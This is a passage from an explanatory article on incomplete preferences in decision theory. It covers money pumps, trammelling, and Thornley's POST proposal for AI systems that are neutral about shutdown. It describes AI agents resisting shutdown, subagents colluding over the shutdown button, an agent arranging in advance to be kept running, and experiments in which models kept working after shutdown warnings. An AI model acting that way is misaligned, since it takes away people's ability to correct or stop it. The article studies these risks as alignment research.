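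Under each of the four permitted plans, the agent ends up with either A+ or B. If q is its overall chance of A+, the music subagent expects 3 − q and the pay subagent expects 1 + 2q, just as in the deal. A higher q is better for the pay subagent and worse for the music subagent, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer any deal of this kind to what it would do anyway.

The same point applies to other trees where committing itself would make the agent follow a plan already open to it. If the agent strictly preferred that plan to the plan it was about to follow, DSM would have ruled out the plan it was about to follow at the start. Petersen asked Wentworth for an example of a commitment that the agent, rather than its negotiating subagents, would strictly prefer to following DSM. Wentworth expected that a single agent would bind itself wherever subagents would trade, but said he had never worked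 through the mathematics.

The result depends on which rule the agent follows. Thornley's rule in *There are no coherence theorems* still allows an agent to keep A in this tree. An agent that followed only that rule and expected to keep A would strictly prefer to commit itself to making both exchanges. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore has more force against Thornley's original proposal than against Petersen's.

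A DSM agent might also want to bind itself if it can't control its own choices at a preferential gap. Suppose there is a fourth job, half law and half music, that both subagents value at 2.6. The agent can't rank it against A+ or B, and DSM allows all three. If the agent expects to pick A+ or B with equal chances, its subagents expect 2.5 and 2, so both would prefer the mixed job and the agent would have a reason to commit to it. DSM would reject the coin toss if the agent treated it as one of its plans, so the problem arises only if choosing arbitrarily is something that happens to the agent rather than something it decides to do.

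An agent might also want to complete its preferences to save computation, since it would then have fewer plans to compare. But this saving works like a small sweetening. If the agent expects that completing its preferences would lead it to the law job and that DSM would lead it to the orchestra, the saving need not make it prefer either course. If it expected the same job either way, it would prefer the method that takes less computation.

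A DSM agent might still complete its preferences. DSM lets it put either subagent in charge from the start, because each would then follow a permitted plan. Petersen's argument removes one reason to expect the agent to complete its preferences, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep them incomplete.

### The rejoinder about collusion

A commenter in the same discussion said that Petersen had answered the wrong objection. According to the commenter, the objection was that a DSM agent can't be made better off because it already does what bargaining subagents would do, not that someone could make it better off. Such bargaining is sometimes called collusion, because the subagents cooperate to get around the vetoes that were supposed to restrain them. The commenter added that the agent need not literally contain subagents, since it could notice that its preferences divide into parts and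 trade one part against another to gain resources.

Collusion matters here because of Thornley's shutdown proposal. Wentworth modelled a simplified version with two subagents. One always prefers that people press the shutdown button and, apart from that, cares only about what happens if they do. The other always prefers that people don't press it and, apart from that, cares only about what happens if they don't. Wentworth worried that the two would trade. The system might then work to get the button pressed when that greatly benefited the first subagent, and to prevent it when that greatly benefited the second.

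The commenter posed a dilemma. Suppose a series of actions starts with the button unpressed, passes through states in which it is pressed, and ends in an unpressed state that is better than the first. The agent can't compare the intermediate states with the starting state. If it refuses to go through them, it gives up a sure gain. If it goes through them, it behaves like a set of subagents that work together.

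For the agent with the jobs, the second half of the dilemma is correct. To get from A to A+, it has to pass through B, and bargaining subagents would take the same route. But this bargaining doesn't have to complete the agent's preferences. The subagents that voted on whole plans captured the sure gain without closing the gap between A+ and B. The commenter's example does rule out an agent that never moves between options it can't compare and also never misses a gain. A designer who hoped that gaps would keep an AI system from ever influencing the button would need to add something else. Petersen agrees that DSM is not sufficient for this and says that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements to achieve it.

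DSM also allows plans that bargaining subagents would reject. If the pay subagent could fall back on its veto, it would reject any deal that gave it less than 1.2, but DSM allows the plan of ending with B in every case, which gives that subagent only 1. Subagents with vetoes would agree only on values of q from 0.1 to 0.4, while DSM allows values as low as 0 and as high as 1. Petersen similarly observes that when DSM leaves two options open, the agent might always take the first, always take the second, or switch between them. This doesn't look like two subagents negotiating over their shares of the choices.

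Petersen's more basic answer is that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not consist of subagents. Combining subagents with complete preferences may be one way to build an agent whose preferences look incomplete, and Petersen accepts that collusion would be a major obstacle to this approach. But a single agent whose own preferences have gaps has no subagents that could collude.

The two sides disagree about how many subagents the model should have. The representation theorem that Petersen uses requires one for every complete ranking consistent with the agent's preferences. The three jobs have five such rankings, since B can come above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. Wentworth considered this overkill, because two rankings are enough to determine the agent's preferences.

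The number of members makes no difference to what the agent prefers among the jobs, but it can change the deal. Suppose the members draw lots with equal chances and the winner takes charge. With two members, the agent has an even chance of getting A+. With five, three would choose A+, one would choose B and one wouldn't mind, so the chance of A+ is at least three in five. The agent's preferences don't determine which committee is the right one, so they can't determine what its subagents would agree to. Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies more directly to a real committee, such as a company board, than to a single mind, because on a real committee there is a fact about who the members are and what each would get if talks failed.

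### What the deal depends on

The subagents in the example agree that the chance of starting with A is 0.2. Suppose instead that the music subagent puts it at m and the pay subagent at p. With vetoes, they expect 3 − 2m and 1 + p. The same deal now benefits both only if q is less than 2m and greater than p/2. If m is 0.05 and p is 0.3, no fixed q works, because it would have to be below 0.1 and above 0.15. They could still agree to exchange A for A+ whenever the agent starts with A, and to keep B whenever it starts with B. Each would expect to gain, as long as neither was certain that the agent would start with B. Differing beliefs can therefore rule out the deal that puts one subagent in charge, while still allowing the more limited deal that keeps the gap.

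The original deal, with q between 0.1 and 0.4, also has to be in place before the agent learns which job it has started with. If the agent knows that it has started with B, the music subagent already has its favourite job and would lose from any deal with q above 0. If the agent knows that it has started with A, both subagents gain from a deal provided that q is more than 0.5, since the pay subagent must be compensated for giving up A. An agent that has had the orchestra job all along, and expects only the offers described here, has nothing to gain by committing itself to accept A+ later.

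The deal must also be enforceable. Once the agent has B, the music subagent would do better by vetoing the exchange for A+. The pay subagent can foresee this, so it won't agree to give up A unless something prevents the veto. A group might enforce the deal through a contract or through its members' need to keep each other's trust. A single agent that follows the veto rule needs some way to stop itself from applying the rule once it has B. But it could use the same ability to carry out the more limited plan, in which it ends up with A+ if it started with A and keeps B if it started with B, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences to get the gain. A DSM agent doesn't need enforcement, because it has no preference against either option when it reaches the second exchange.

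Most of the disagreement is about what an agent does when it has no preference between two options. Wentworth said in the discussion that he normally takes "no preference" to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other, while Petersen takes it to mean that the agent may choose either. An agent with incomplete preferences will miss gains on Wentworth's reading unless it binds itself, but on Petersen's it can take them without doing so. The two readings predict different behaviour, so finding out which one fits a given agent would require observing whether it gives up A when it knows that A+ will be available later.

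An agent might also refuse to trade because it cares about staying where it is. A lawyer may have had no preference between law and music before she began, but now be unwilling to leave her colleagues. Her refusal then expresses a preference, and "A+ after two changes of job" is a different outcome from A+ at the start. If she would rather avoid the changes than gain $1,000, on every way of weighing pay against music, keeping A is not a loss, and she has no reason to commit herself to giving it up.

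## Whether repeated choices make preferences complete in effect

An agent with incomplete preferences might still come to act as if they were complete. Thornley's rule forbids an agent to choose anything that it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the law job (A) for the orchestra job (B), it will therefore always choose B over A-, the law job with $1,000 less, just as it would if it strictly preferred B to A-. Several commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* suspected that the rule avoids money pumps only by completing the agent's preferences. One of them granted that the agent internally has an incomplete ranking and a memory, but argued that if it ran long enough to meet most of the offers people might make, its behavior would look as if its preferences were complete.

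Thornley accepted part of this, but replied that the agent's preferences become complete in effect only after it has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. Specifically, for every pair of options between which the agent has a preferential gap, it must have turned down something that it strictly prefers to one of the two.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the agent has a gap between each of three law jobs (A-, A and A+) and each of three orchestra jobs (B-, B and B+). It doesn't strictly prefer anything to A+ or B+, so no refusal can settle the choice between them. If salaries could rise without limit, then however many offers the agent had received, there would still be a law job and an orchestra job better than any it had refused.

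The condition also needs a small correction. If the agent has turned down both A+ and B+, perhaps for a third career, the rule excludes both A and B, so it favours neither. An agent that knows its offers in advance can avoid this position, but one that gets unexpected offers may not. Further refusals can therefore leave two options unranked again after earlier refusals had led the rule to favour one of them.

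Thornley also thinks it matters when agents fill the gaps in their preferences. An argument that agents must complete all their preferences before they act would be much stronger than an argument that they will fill particular gaps when particular offers arise. If the offers an agent receives never form a money pump, it has no reason to fill any gaps.

### Reliable choice and preference

Another commenter asked how a policy of always choosing B over A- differs from a strict preference for B over A-. Thornley answered that this depends on what "preference" means. If preferring B to A- just means reliably choosing B when both are available, then adopting the policy amounts to forming the preference. But one could also require the agent to take opportunities to make B more likely and A- less likely, which an agent can follow the policy without doing.

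The commenter replied that such an agent might be vulnerable to a money pump that uses gambles. At the last node of the single-souring tree, an exploiter could offer two gambles with different chances of A- and B, instead of a choice between A- and B themselves.

On the two utility functions used earlier, the agent strictly prefers A to a gamble between B and A- only if the chance of B is at most one in seven. Once the agent has turned down A, Thornley's rule therefore excludes a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of B but allows one with a 20 per cent chance. The second gamble scores 8.2 on pay and 2.4 on music, against 10 and 2 for A. The agent may even choose the second gamble over B.

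The exploiter doesn't gain a sure profit from this, because the gamble scores higher than A on music. But the agent also isn't acting as if it strictly preferred B to A-, because an agent with that preference that satisfied independence would always prefer the higher chance of B. So the rule produces only part of the behavior that usually goes with a preference.

Preferences can change for other reasons. One commenter suggested that choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option because you chose it, makes people more coherent over time. A lawyer with this bias might really come to prefer law to music. Neither Thornley's rule nor Petersen's results cover this kind of change, since both take the agent's preferences as fixed.

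### Testing for a gap from outside

Thornley replied to the objection that decision theory treats agents as black boxes. He said that making predictions from coherence requires specifying what the agent's preferences are about, and that an observer can then detect a preferential gap without looking inside the agent.

In the two-career example, the observer in his test already knows that the agent strictly prefers A+, the law job with $1,000 more, to A.

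1. The observer offers A or B, and the agent takes A. So it doesn't strictly prefer B to A.
2. The observer offers to exchange A for B, and the agent accepts. So it doesn't strictly prefer A to B.
3. The observer offers to exchange B for A+. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would strictly prefer A+ to B and accept. If it refuses, it has a gap between A and B.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule can refuse the last offer, since it doesn't strictly prefer anything it has turned down to B. Its choices can therefore still reveal some gaps in its preferences.

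The test works only if the agent treats each offer as the last. Suppose an agent with complete preferences ranked B above both law jobs and knew about all three offers. It could take A at first, because it could exchange A later for free, then move to B and stay there. It would make the same choices as an agent with a gap in its preferences.

A negative result shows little, because an agent with a gap may also accept A+. If such an agent tossed a coin for each choice, it would reveal its gap in one run out of eight. Over twenty separate runs, the chance of at least one positive result would be about 93 per cent. Once the agent has refused A+, however, Thornley's rule forbids it to take A, so another run with the same salaries would begin with a forced choice of B. To keep the runs separate, the observer would have to raise the salaries each time or test copies of the agent that don't share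 a memory.

The test is also a behavioural version of the small-improvement argument, and it has the same weakness, since an agent with complete preferences but intransitive indifference could make the same three choices. Van Hees and colleagues add that such arguments need not reveal a problem for the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the agent's preferences are complete. Strong maximality, the rule behind DSM, is consistent with this, because it permits some options for the agent with gaps in its preferences but none for the agent with intransitive indifference.

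### Fitting one ranking to several choices

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader asked for a case in which no complete ranking could represent the choices of an agent with gaps in its preferences. Petersen replied with an example in which the agent makes two choices. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent will take A+ or B. The agent's incomplete ranking predicts this, but so does a complete ranking that ranks A+ and B equally, above A. If the agent is then offered A+, B and B+, the complete ranking predicts B+ for certain, since B+ is better than B and B is ranked equally with A+. The incomplete ranking correctly allows that the agent may take A+.

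The reader wondered whether this relied on preferences about intermediate steps, so Petersen gave an example in which the agent makes two choices and keeps what it gets from both. Suppose someone will work for two years. She can have A or B+ in the first year, and A+ or B in the second. She cares which two contracts she gets but not about their order. There are four possible pairs:

- **A and A+:** permissible.
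- **A and B:** not permissible, because she could have had B+ and A+ instead.
- **B+ and A+:** permissible.
- **B+ and B:** permissible.

If she were indifferent between A and B+, she would have to prefer A to B, and so A+ to B. She could then never choose B+ and B, although her incomplete preferences allow it. Every other complete ranking also rules out at least one pair that her incomplete preferences allow. To allow both pairs that contain A+, a ranking must make A and B+ equal. To allow both pairs that contain B+, it must make A+ and B equal. No ranking can do both, because B+ would then be equal to A, which is worse than A+, which is equal to B, which is worse than B+.

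Anyone who watched her for only two years would see one pair, and some complete ranking fits each permissible pair. Petersen agrees that one can always rationalize a decision after the fact, but says prediction is harder. The reader replied that this makes incomplete preferences useful for predicting agents but not for designing them, because if complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, a designer could build an agent that has them. Another writer on LessWrong has similarly claimed that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, there is an equally powerful agent with complete preferences, which will often be simpler.

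This reply is right about any one outcome, but it fails if the designer wants all three pairs to remain possible, since no complete ranking of the contracts allows that. The designer could avoid this problem by assigning utilities to whole histories, including the agent's own actions, but as Bales argued, such a utility function can fit any behaviour.

### Two meanings of trammelling

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* introduces "trammelling" as the concern that an agent following DSM will eventually behave like an agent with complete preferences, either in certain decision trees or after enough varied ones. In the discussion, Petersen defines it more narrowly, as repeated choice shrinking the set of options that the agent may choose.

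Wentworth instead calls an agent trammelled if its actual choices come to fit a single complete ordering, regardless of what else it was allowed to choose. Suppose an agent is offered A+ or B every year, may take either, and always takes B. It may be trammelled in Wentworth's sense, since it chooses as if it preferred B to A+, but it is not trammelled in Petersen's sense, because A+ is still permissible.

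### Trees the agent knows in advance

Petersen wrote the argument about known trees with Eric Chen. It starts from Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require and those the agent makes. If an agent has a gap between A and B and takes A, B was still permissible, and the agent can still take B later. If the tree contains further choices between the two, every plan is permissible, because every plan ends in A or B and DSM restricts only the final outcome, not the choices that lead to it.

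A harder case has the form of the single-souring tree. The agent can take A+ at once, or move on and choose between A and B. If it moves on, DSM requires it to take B, and an observer could predict this by treating the agent as preferring B to both law jobs. Petersen replies that nothing has changed since the start. A was never permissible, because the agent strictly prefers A+, and everyone could have known beforehand that it wouldn't end up with A.

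*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares this agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. If the hay and water are each five metres away in different directions, an onlooker can tell which one the mule has picked as soon as it starts walking, even though the choice was arbitrary.

One might object that the agent will face new offers after the tree ends, but according to Petersen, these just continue the old tree. If the agent gave them some probability beforehand, its plan already covers them, because a plan specifies what to do in every contingency. Any restriction on later choices was therefore part of the initial choice among plans.

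Petersen also discusses a tree in which chance decides whether the choice between A and B arises. There, Petersen takes the agent to be bound to choose B, because it could have had A+. That is too quick. Suppose the agent can take A+ or B. If it takes B, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will later offer it A in exchange. It has three plans:

| Plan | Pay function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
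| Take A+ | 11 | 3 |
| Take B and refuse A if it is offered | 5 | 8 |
| Take B and accept A if it is offered | 5.5 | 7.4 |

No plan beats another on both functions, so DSM allows all three. The agent may turn down A+, receive the unlikely offer and end up with A. If the offer has probability p, the plan of accepting it scores 5 + 5p on pay and 8 − 6p on music. A+ beats this plan only if p is at least 5/6, so an agent that plans ahead has to refuse A only when the offer is very likely.

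### Trees that grow

The argument about plans doesn't apply to offers that never occurred to the agent. Petersen calls this unawareness and distinguishes it from uncertainty, in which the agent gives every possible continuation some probability. An unaware agent reaches what it took to be the end of the decision tree and discovers another choice there. Petersen's results about unawareness cover trees without chance events, and Petersen leaves trees that combine unawareness and chance for later work.

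Some surprises don't add new prospects. Suppose the agent chooses B over A+ and then learns that it can still exchange B for A+. It may keep B or make the exchange, just as it could choose either at the start. Petersen proves more generally that if the agent was free to choose between two prospects before the tree grew, and both are still available, it remains free to choose between them. The proof again uses Set Contraction.

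Trammelling can occur when an agent unexpectedly gets a new prospect. Suppose the agent turns down A+ and takes B, then finds that it must choose between B and A, a choice it hadn't considered. It has a gap between A and B, so without this history it could have taken either. But if it takes A now, it will end up with a prospect that it strictly disprefers to A+, which it could have had. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by comparing the prospects in the original tree and its new part together. Only A+ and B are strongly maximal among these, and A+ is no longer available, so the agent must keep B.

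This is trammelling in Petersen's own sense, since the agent's history has removed a permissible option. Thornley's rule gives the same result. The agent could keep the option open by ignoring its history, but it would then risk losing $1,000. In this kind of case, it can't both keep the option open and be sure of avoiding the loss.

Oddly, an agent that gave the offer of A a 10 per cent chance may accept it, while an agent that never thought of the offer must refuse it. Petersen's extension treats the discovered path as if it had been certain from the start, although neither agent had reason to expect it.

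### How far trammelling can go

To show that the effect is limited, Petersen divides prospects into comparability classes. The agent can compare any two prospects in the same class, but has a gap between any two from different classes. The law jobs form one class and the orchestra jobs another. Under some assumptions, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that the agent's choice always stays open among at least as many prospects as there are classes.

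An agent's history can rule out a prospect only if the history contains something the agent strictly prefers to it. The agent strictly prefers nothing to the best prospect in a class, because it ranks that prospect at least as high as everything else in the class and can't compare it with anything outside. So no history can rule that prospect out, and the agent may always choose freely among the best members of different classes.

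With the three law jobs and three orchestra jobs, there are nine pairs that contain one of each. The guarantee covers only the pair of A+ and B+. What happens to the other eight depends on the agent's history. Suppose the agent turns down A+ for an orchestra job, later loses that job without warning, and has to choose from one of these pairs:

| Later choice | Number of pairs | If it turned down A+ for B- | If it turned down A+ for B+ |
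|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or B+ | 1 | either | either |
| A+ or a worse orchestra job (B or B-) | 2 | either | A+ |
| A or A- against B+ | 2 | B+ | B+ |
| A or A- against B or B- | 4 | the orchestra job | either |

An agent that took B- must favour the orchestra in six of the nine pairs. The history of an agent that took B+ settles only four pairs, two in favour of law and two in favour of music. In the last row, the agent has already seen something better than both options, so its history gives it no reason to favour either.

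The guarantee therefore allows a lot of trammelling. With 100 salary levels in each career, there are 10,000 pairs of a law job and an orchestra job, and an agent that turned down the best law job for the worst orchestra job would have to choose the orchestra in 9,900 of them. Petersen's summary describes the result as an upper bound on completion, set by the number of mutually incomparable options. Strictly, it is a lower bound on how many prospects stay open, not on the share of gaps that survive. The guarantee also helps only if the best prospects are on offer. If the agent never again gets a choice between A+ and B+, its history may settle every choice it does get.

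The division into classes requires comparability to be transitive: if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps don't meet this condition. If an extra $200,000 would settle the choice in favour of law, the agent can compare the very well-paid law job with both A and B, although it can't compare A with B. Another of Petersen's results doesn't need the condition. Under that result, choice stays open among mutually incomparable prospects if the agent prefers no other prospect to any of them. But if the agent prefers the very well-paid law job to everything else, that job is the only such prospect, so the result doesn't guarantee that any gap survives.

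Each class must also have a best member. Petersen illustrates the result with prospects that have two features. The agent can compare two prospects only if they match on the first feature, and then prefers the one with more of the second. The agent remains free to choose among the prospects that have the most of the second feature for each value of the first. If the second feature has no upper limit, as with unlimited salaries, no such prospects exist. Some gap would still remain after any finite number of offers, but no particular gap would be certain to remain.

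### Wentworth's criticism

A couple of months after the article appeared, Wentworth tentatively concluded that what it proves isn't useful. As he understands DSM, the agent picks a permissible plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences consistent with that plan. Petersen says that this isn't trammelling, because other plans were permissible. Wentworth compares this to saying that an agent whose preferences become complete over time isn't trammelled as long as nobody knows in advance which complete preferences it will end up with. He thinks DSM makes all the trammelling happen at the first step rather than preventing it.

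Petersen replied with the example of an agent that picks B when offered A, A+ and B. This choice doesn't show that the agent strictly prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ if it were offered the same three options again. Petersen says the same of an agent choosing among plans. The agent may follow one plan without preferring it to the others, and following it doesn't change which plans were permissible at the outset.

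This answers the claim that the agent had complete preferences when it chose. But if the tree covers the agent's whole life, nobody will ever offer it the same plans again, so the evidence that it could have chosen differently has to come from other copies of the agent or from knowledge of how it works.

Wentworth's description can be made exact for a single life without chance events. Suppose the worker on yearly contracts can have A or B this year and A+ or B next year. If she took A this year and B next year, an observer would see signs of a gap, since no complete and transitive ranking fits both choices. But if she knows both offers in advance, DSM forbids that pair of choices, because she could have B this year and A+ next year instead.

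The point holds generally if the agent knows all its offers, its earlier choices don't affect the later ones, and it cares only about which contracts it gets in total. If no complete ranking fits a series of choices, the series must contain a cycle. By choosing the other way at each step of the cycle, the agent could have got contracts that were all at least as good, and at least one that was better. So under these conditions, an agent that follows DSM will never reveal the gap in its preferences during its lifetime.

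Chance events change this. An agent that turns down A+ for B, and then trades B for A if that unlikely offer comes, doesn't behave like any expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs. To make that trade, a maximizer would have to value A at least as highly as B. But then it would value A+ more than any gamble between A and B, so it wouldn't have turned A+ down. DSM permits this plan, so Wentworth is wrong to say that every permissible plan fits some complete set of preferences.

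This exception disappears if the agent can randomize at the start. A plan that gives a 10 per cent chance of A+ and a 90 per cent chance of B scores 5.6 on pay and 7.5 on music, which beats 5.5 and 7.4. In a known tree where the agent can randomize freely among its plans, every plan that no other plan beats maximizes expected utility under some fixed weighting of pay and music. This follows from the same geometry as the complete class theorem. In such a tree, DSM therefore allows only plans that some expected-utility maximizer would follow.

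### Gaps in what the agent does

Wentworth then asked what preferences an observer would infer from a DSM agent's choices (its revealed preferences). Petersen answered that choices alone usually don't determine preferences, and compared the problem to one equation with two unknowns. An agent that takes A over B may prefer A, be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap, and when the options are gambles, its choice also depends on its beliefs.

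Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that some patterns of behaviour do imply a gap. His example was an AI system that never spends resources to affect whether people press its shutdown button, but does spend them to get better results whether or not they press it. For a similar pattern with the two careers, suppose an agent won't pay $100 to move from law to music or from music to law, whether the law job is A or A+, but will pay $100 to move from A to A+. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would also pay $100 to exchange B for A+, since it would still be $900 better off than with A. So it must have either a gap or intransitive indifference.

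DSM doesn't guarantee this pattern. If the agent has B and someone offers it A for $100, it has a preferential gap between B and A with $100 less, so it may pay or refuse. An observer who saw some copies of the agent pay and others refuse could infer that it lacked a strict preference, but wouldn't see it reliably leave the choice alone. Petersen accepts that arbitrary choice isn't what Thornley's shutdown proposal needs, and leaves the needed behaviour to the proposal's other requirements.

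Petersen has a different reason for caring about which plans are permissible at the start. If several are, Petersen argues, the agent doesn't mind which one it gets, and so doesn't mind shifting probability from one to another. This is true of any two options with a gap between them, but not in general. In the earlier example of a job that is half law and half music, the agent had a gap between the mixed job and each of A+ and B, but it strictly preferred the mixed job to a coin toss between A+ and B. So it would mind shifting probability from the mixed job to an even chance of the other two, although all three are permissible.

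In a later exchange with Wentworth, Thornley conceded that an agent that avoids losses in a money pump acts as if it had completed its preferences. In the single-souring tree, it ends up with A or B and never A-, as it would if it were indifferent between A and B and strictly preferred both to A-. That ranking doesn't fit its choices in every tree. An agent with that ranking would always take A+ if later offered A+ or B, but this agent may take B.

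Thornley didn't think this would undermine his proposal. Trammelling can turn a gap into a strict preference, but it can't reverse one the agent already has, and he expects these existing strict preferences to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown. Wentworth was by then reasonably optimistic that the problems could be overcome, but he warned that replacing the veto rule with a better one doesn't by itself ensure that an observer would still find a gap in the agent's behaviour.

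In his discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with Petersen, Wentworth said his main uncertainty was whether a capable DSM agent, under reasonable assumptions about its environment, would keep a gap in its revealed preferences. Petersen saw the trammelling results as grounds for optimism but hadn't yet worked out how DSM would combine with the other requirements of the shutdown proposal, and the exchange ended there. The article concludes that preferences won't become fully complete, and that what matters is whether important gaps disappear. That depends on the agent's preferences and the offers it receives, including offers that involve both surprise and chance, which Petersen's theorems don't cover.

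## Incomplete preferences in trained AI systems

The shutdown proposal that Petersen and Wentworth discussed gives a practical reason for building AI systems with preferential gaps. Thornley wants to train systems that have no preference about when people shut them down. Petersen's rule isn't enough, because it allows a system with such a gap to give something up to delay its shutdown. Thornley has since added conditions under which the system would never do this, and he and his colleagues have trained small systems to have the gap. Other researchers have measured how decisive and consistent ordinary language models are when they compare outcomes, and how this changes as models get larger.

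### Why a designer would want gaps

An AI system with a goal can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Indifference between a short run and a long run would remove that reason, but any improvement to the long run would make the system prefer it and perhaps resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short run would make it seek shutdown. If the system had a preferential gap between the two instead, it would still have no preference after some improvements to either one.

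Thornley set out this idea in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) as the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, then renamed it and argued for it more fully in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. No improvement or worsening of a trajectory is supposed to create a preference between different lengths, whereas an extra $200,000 might create one between law and music.

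Thornley uses "preference" here to mean a pattern of choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Under this definition, a designer can create a gap in an agent's preferences by training it to choose randomly between options.

### From a gap to neutrality

Thornley argues that randomizing between different lengths would not lead a capable agent to choose randomly between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because the agent never chooses between one certain length and another. It gives every possible shutdown time some probability whatever it does, since an agent that gave one zero probability could never learn that it was wrong. Resisting shutdown therefore only shifts probability between lengths, and usually takes time or resources.

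He then adds the principle that an agent with no preference between several prospects won't give anything up to make some of them more likely and others less likely. In his example, an ice cream shop picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, and a customer with no preference among the flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to bias it. Together with the gaps, this principle yields Neutrality, the condition that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times.

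In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in each case, so the agent allows it.

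The principle about shifts is more demanding than the ice cream example suggests. Suppose the agent with the two job offers can pay $1,000 to turn an even chance of A or B into a 90 per cent chance of A- and a 10 per cent chance of B-. Paying raises its expected utility from 7.5 to 8.5 on the pay function but lowers it from 5 to 1.6 on the music function. An agent whose preferences fit a set of utility functions that includes both therefore has a gap between paying and not paying. DSM permits either choice, but Thornley's principle forbids paying. The principle is hard to deny for someone indifferent between the flavours, but someone torn between law and music could reasonably pay for better odds of the law job.

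Thornley gives two further reasons to expect the principle to hold. It would be strange for an agent to let a wheel pick its flavour when it could choose directly, yet pay to bias the wheel when it couldn't. Ordinary training should also discourage such payments. For example, if a robot picks at random between two identical cups of coffee, its user won't want it to bribe the barista for the right-hand one.

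### Complete in deployment

Neutrality leaves many choices open. Suppose one investment adds $1 to the user's account now, and another adds $3 later, provided that the agent is still running. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, by adding transitivity and a weak form of independence. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utility it would get given each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. The first investment scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

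These sums rank all the options that the agent would face in deployment, provided that each option gives some probability to the same finite set of shutdown times. Thornley concludes that the agent's preferences are complete in deployment. The agent has preferential gaps only between prospects with different possible lengths, which it faces in training but, if he is right, never in deployment. In the comments on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, he had agreed with Wentworth that the desired behaviour implies incomplete revealed preferences. His later result complicates this, because someone who observed the agent only in deployment wouldn't find a gap.

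The observer would find a violation of independence instead. Thornley gives an example in a footnote:

- X gives an 80 per cent chance of early shutdown after 1 paperclip and a 20 per cent chance of late shutdown after 6.
- Y gives a 20 per cent chance of early shutdown after 1 and an 80 per cent chance of late shutdown after 5.
- Z gives late shutdown after 1 paperclip for certain.

The agent prefers X to Y because X does equally well if shutdown comes early and better if shutdown comes late. But if a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets Z instead of its choice, it prefers Y. Given late shutdown, it then averages about 1.8 paperclips if it chooses X and 2.8 if it chooses Y.

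The money pump for independence exploits this reversal, so the added conditions expose the agent to a forced loss that the gaps in its preferences alone would not. To avoid the loss, the agent would have to choose Y over X after the toss, even though it would then prefer X.

Thornley accepts that such losses might lead an agent to change its preferences. He expects this to be difficult and to use up resources. He thinks a neutral agent would choose whichever method used the fewest resources, and that people would probably notice it. An exploiter would also have to offer gambles that alter the system's shutdown time, which most people who trade with an AI system couldn't do.

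### Objections to the proposal

Neutral agents can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down before it can earn a further $100. For any given shutdown time, stealing brings in $1 more than honest work, so a neutral agent steals. The user can expect about $3 if the agent steals, compared with $100 if it works honestly. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist shutdown afterwards, so people can retrain it to care about not stealing.

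An agent might also treat its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it thinks that resisting and continuing to run would show that it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Neutrality then no longer rules out resistance, and the sums in Neutrality+ favour it. Thornley argues that surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

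A related problem is that the agent could arrange in advance for another system to keep it running after good news. In Thornley's example, the agent wouldn't resist shutdown once the news had arrived, but making this arrangement beforehand raises its average result given late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.3. Thornley thinks the agent would usually lose more by making such arrangements than it would gain.

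In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game. A fully trained POST agent presses the button half the time, however many more coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he is jailed for evasion, and ignores how paying affects his chance of jail.

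Thornley had considered a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay to protect her car. She reasons badly because she prefers paying and finding the windscreen intact to not paying and finding it smashed. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life. This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but its behaviour still has a drawback for its user, who may well prefer the longer run. The drawback will be large for tasks in which a system has to secure its own running time, and small for tasks in which people decide how long it runs.

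Thorstad also doubts that the gaps are needed. Thornley's theorem about shutdown assumes that an agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. But a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about human wishes could comply for that reason. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for cases where training fails to make an agent care about human wishes, so the disagreement is partly about how likely that failure is.

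The experiments that Thorstad reviews don't settle whether trained AI systems have incomplete preferences. In one study, three leading models kept working after a shutdown warning in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. In a follow-up, three models entirely stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions explained how to allow it.

### Training agents to randomize

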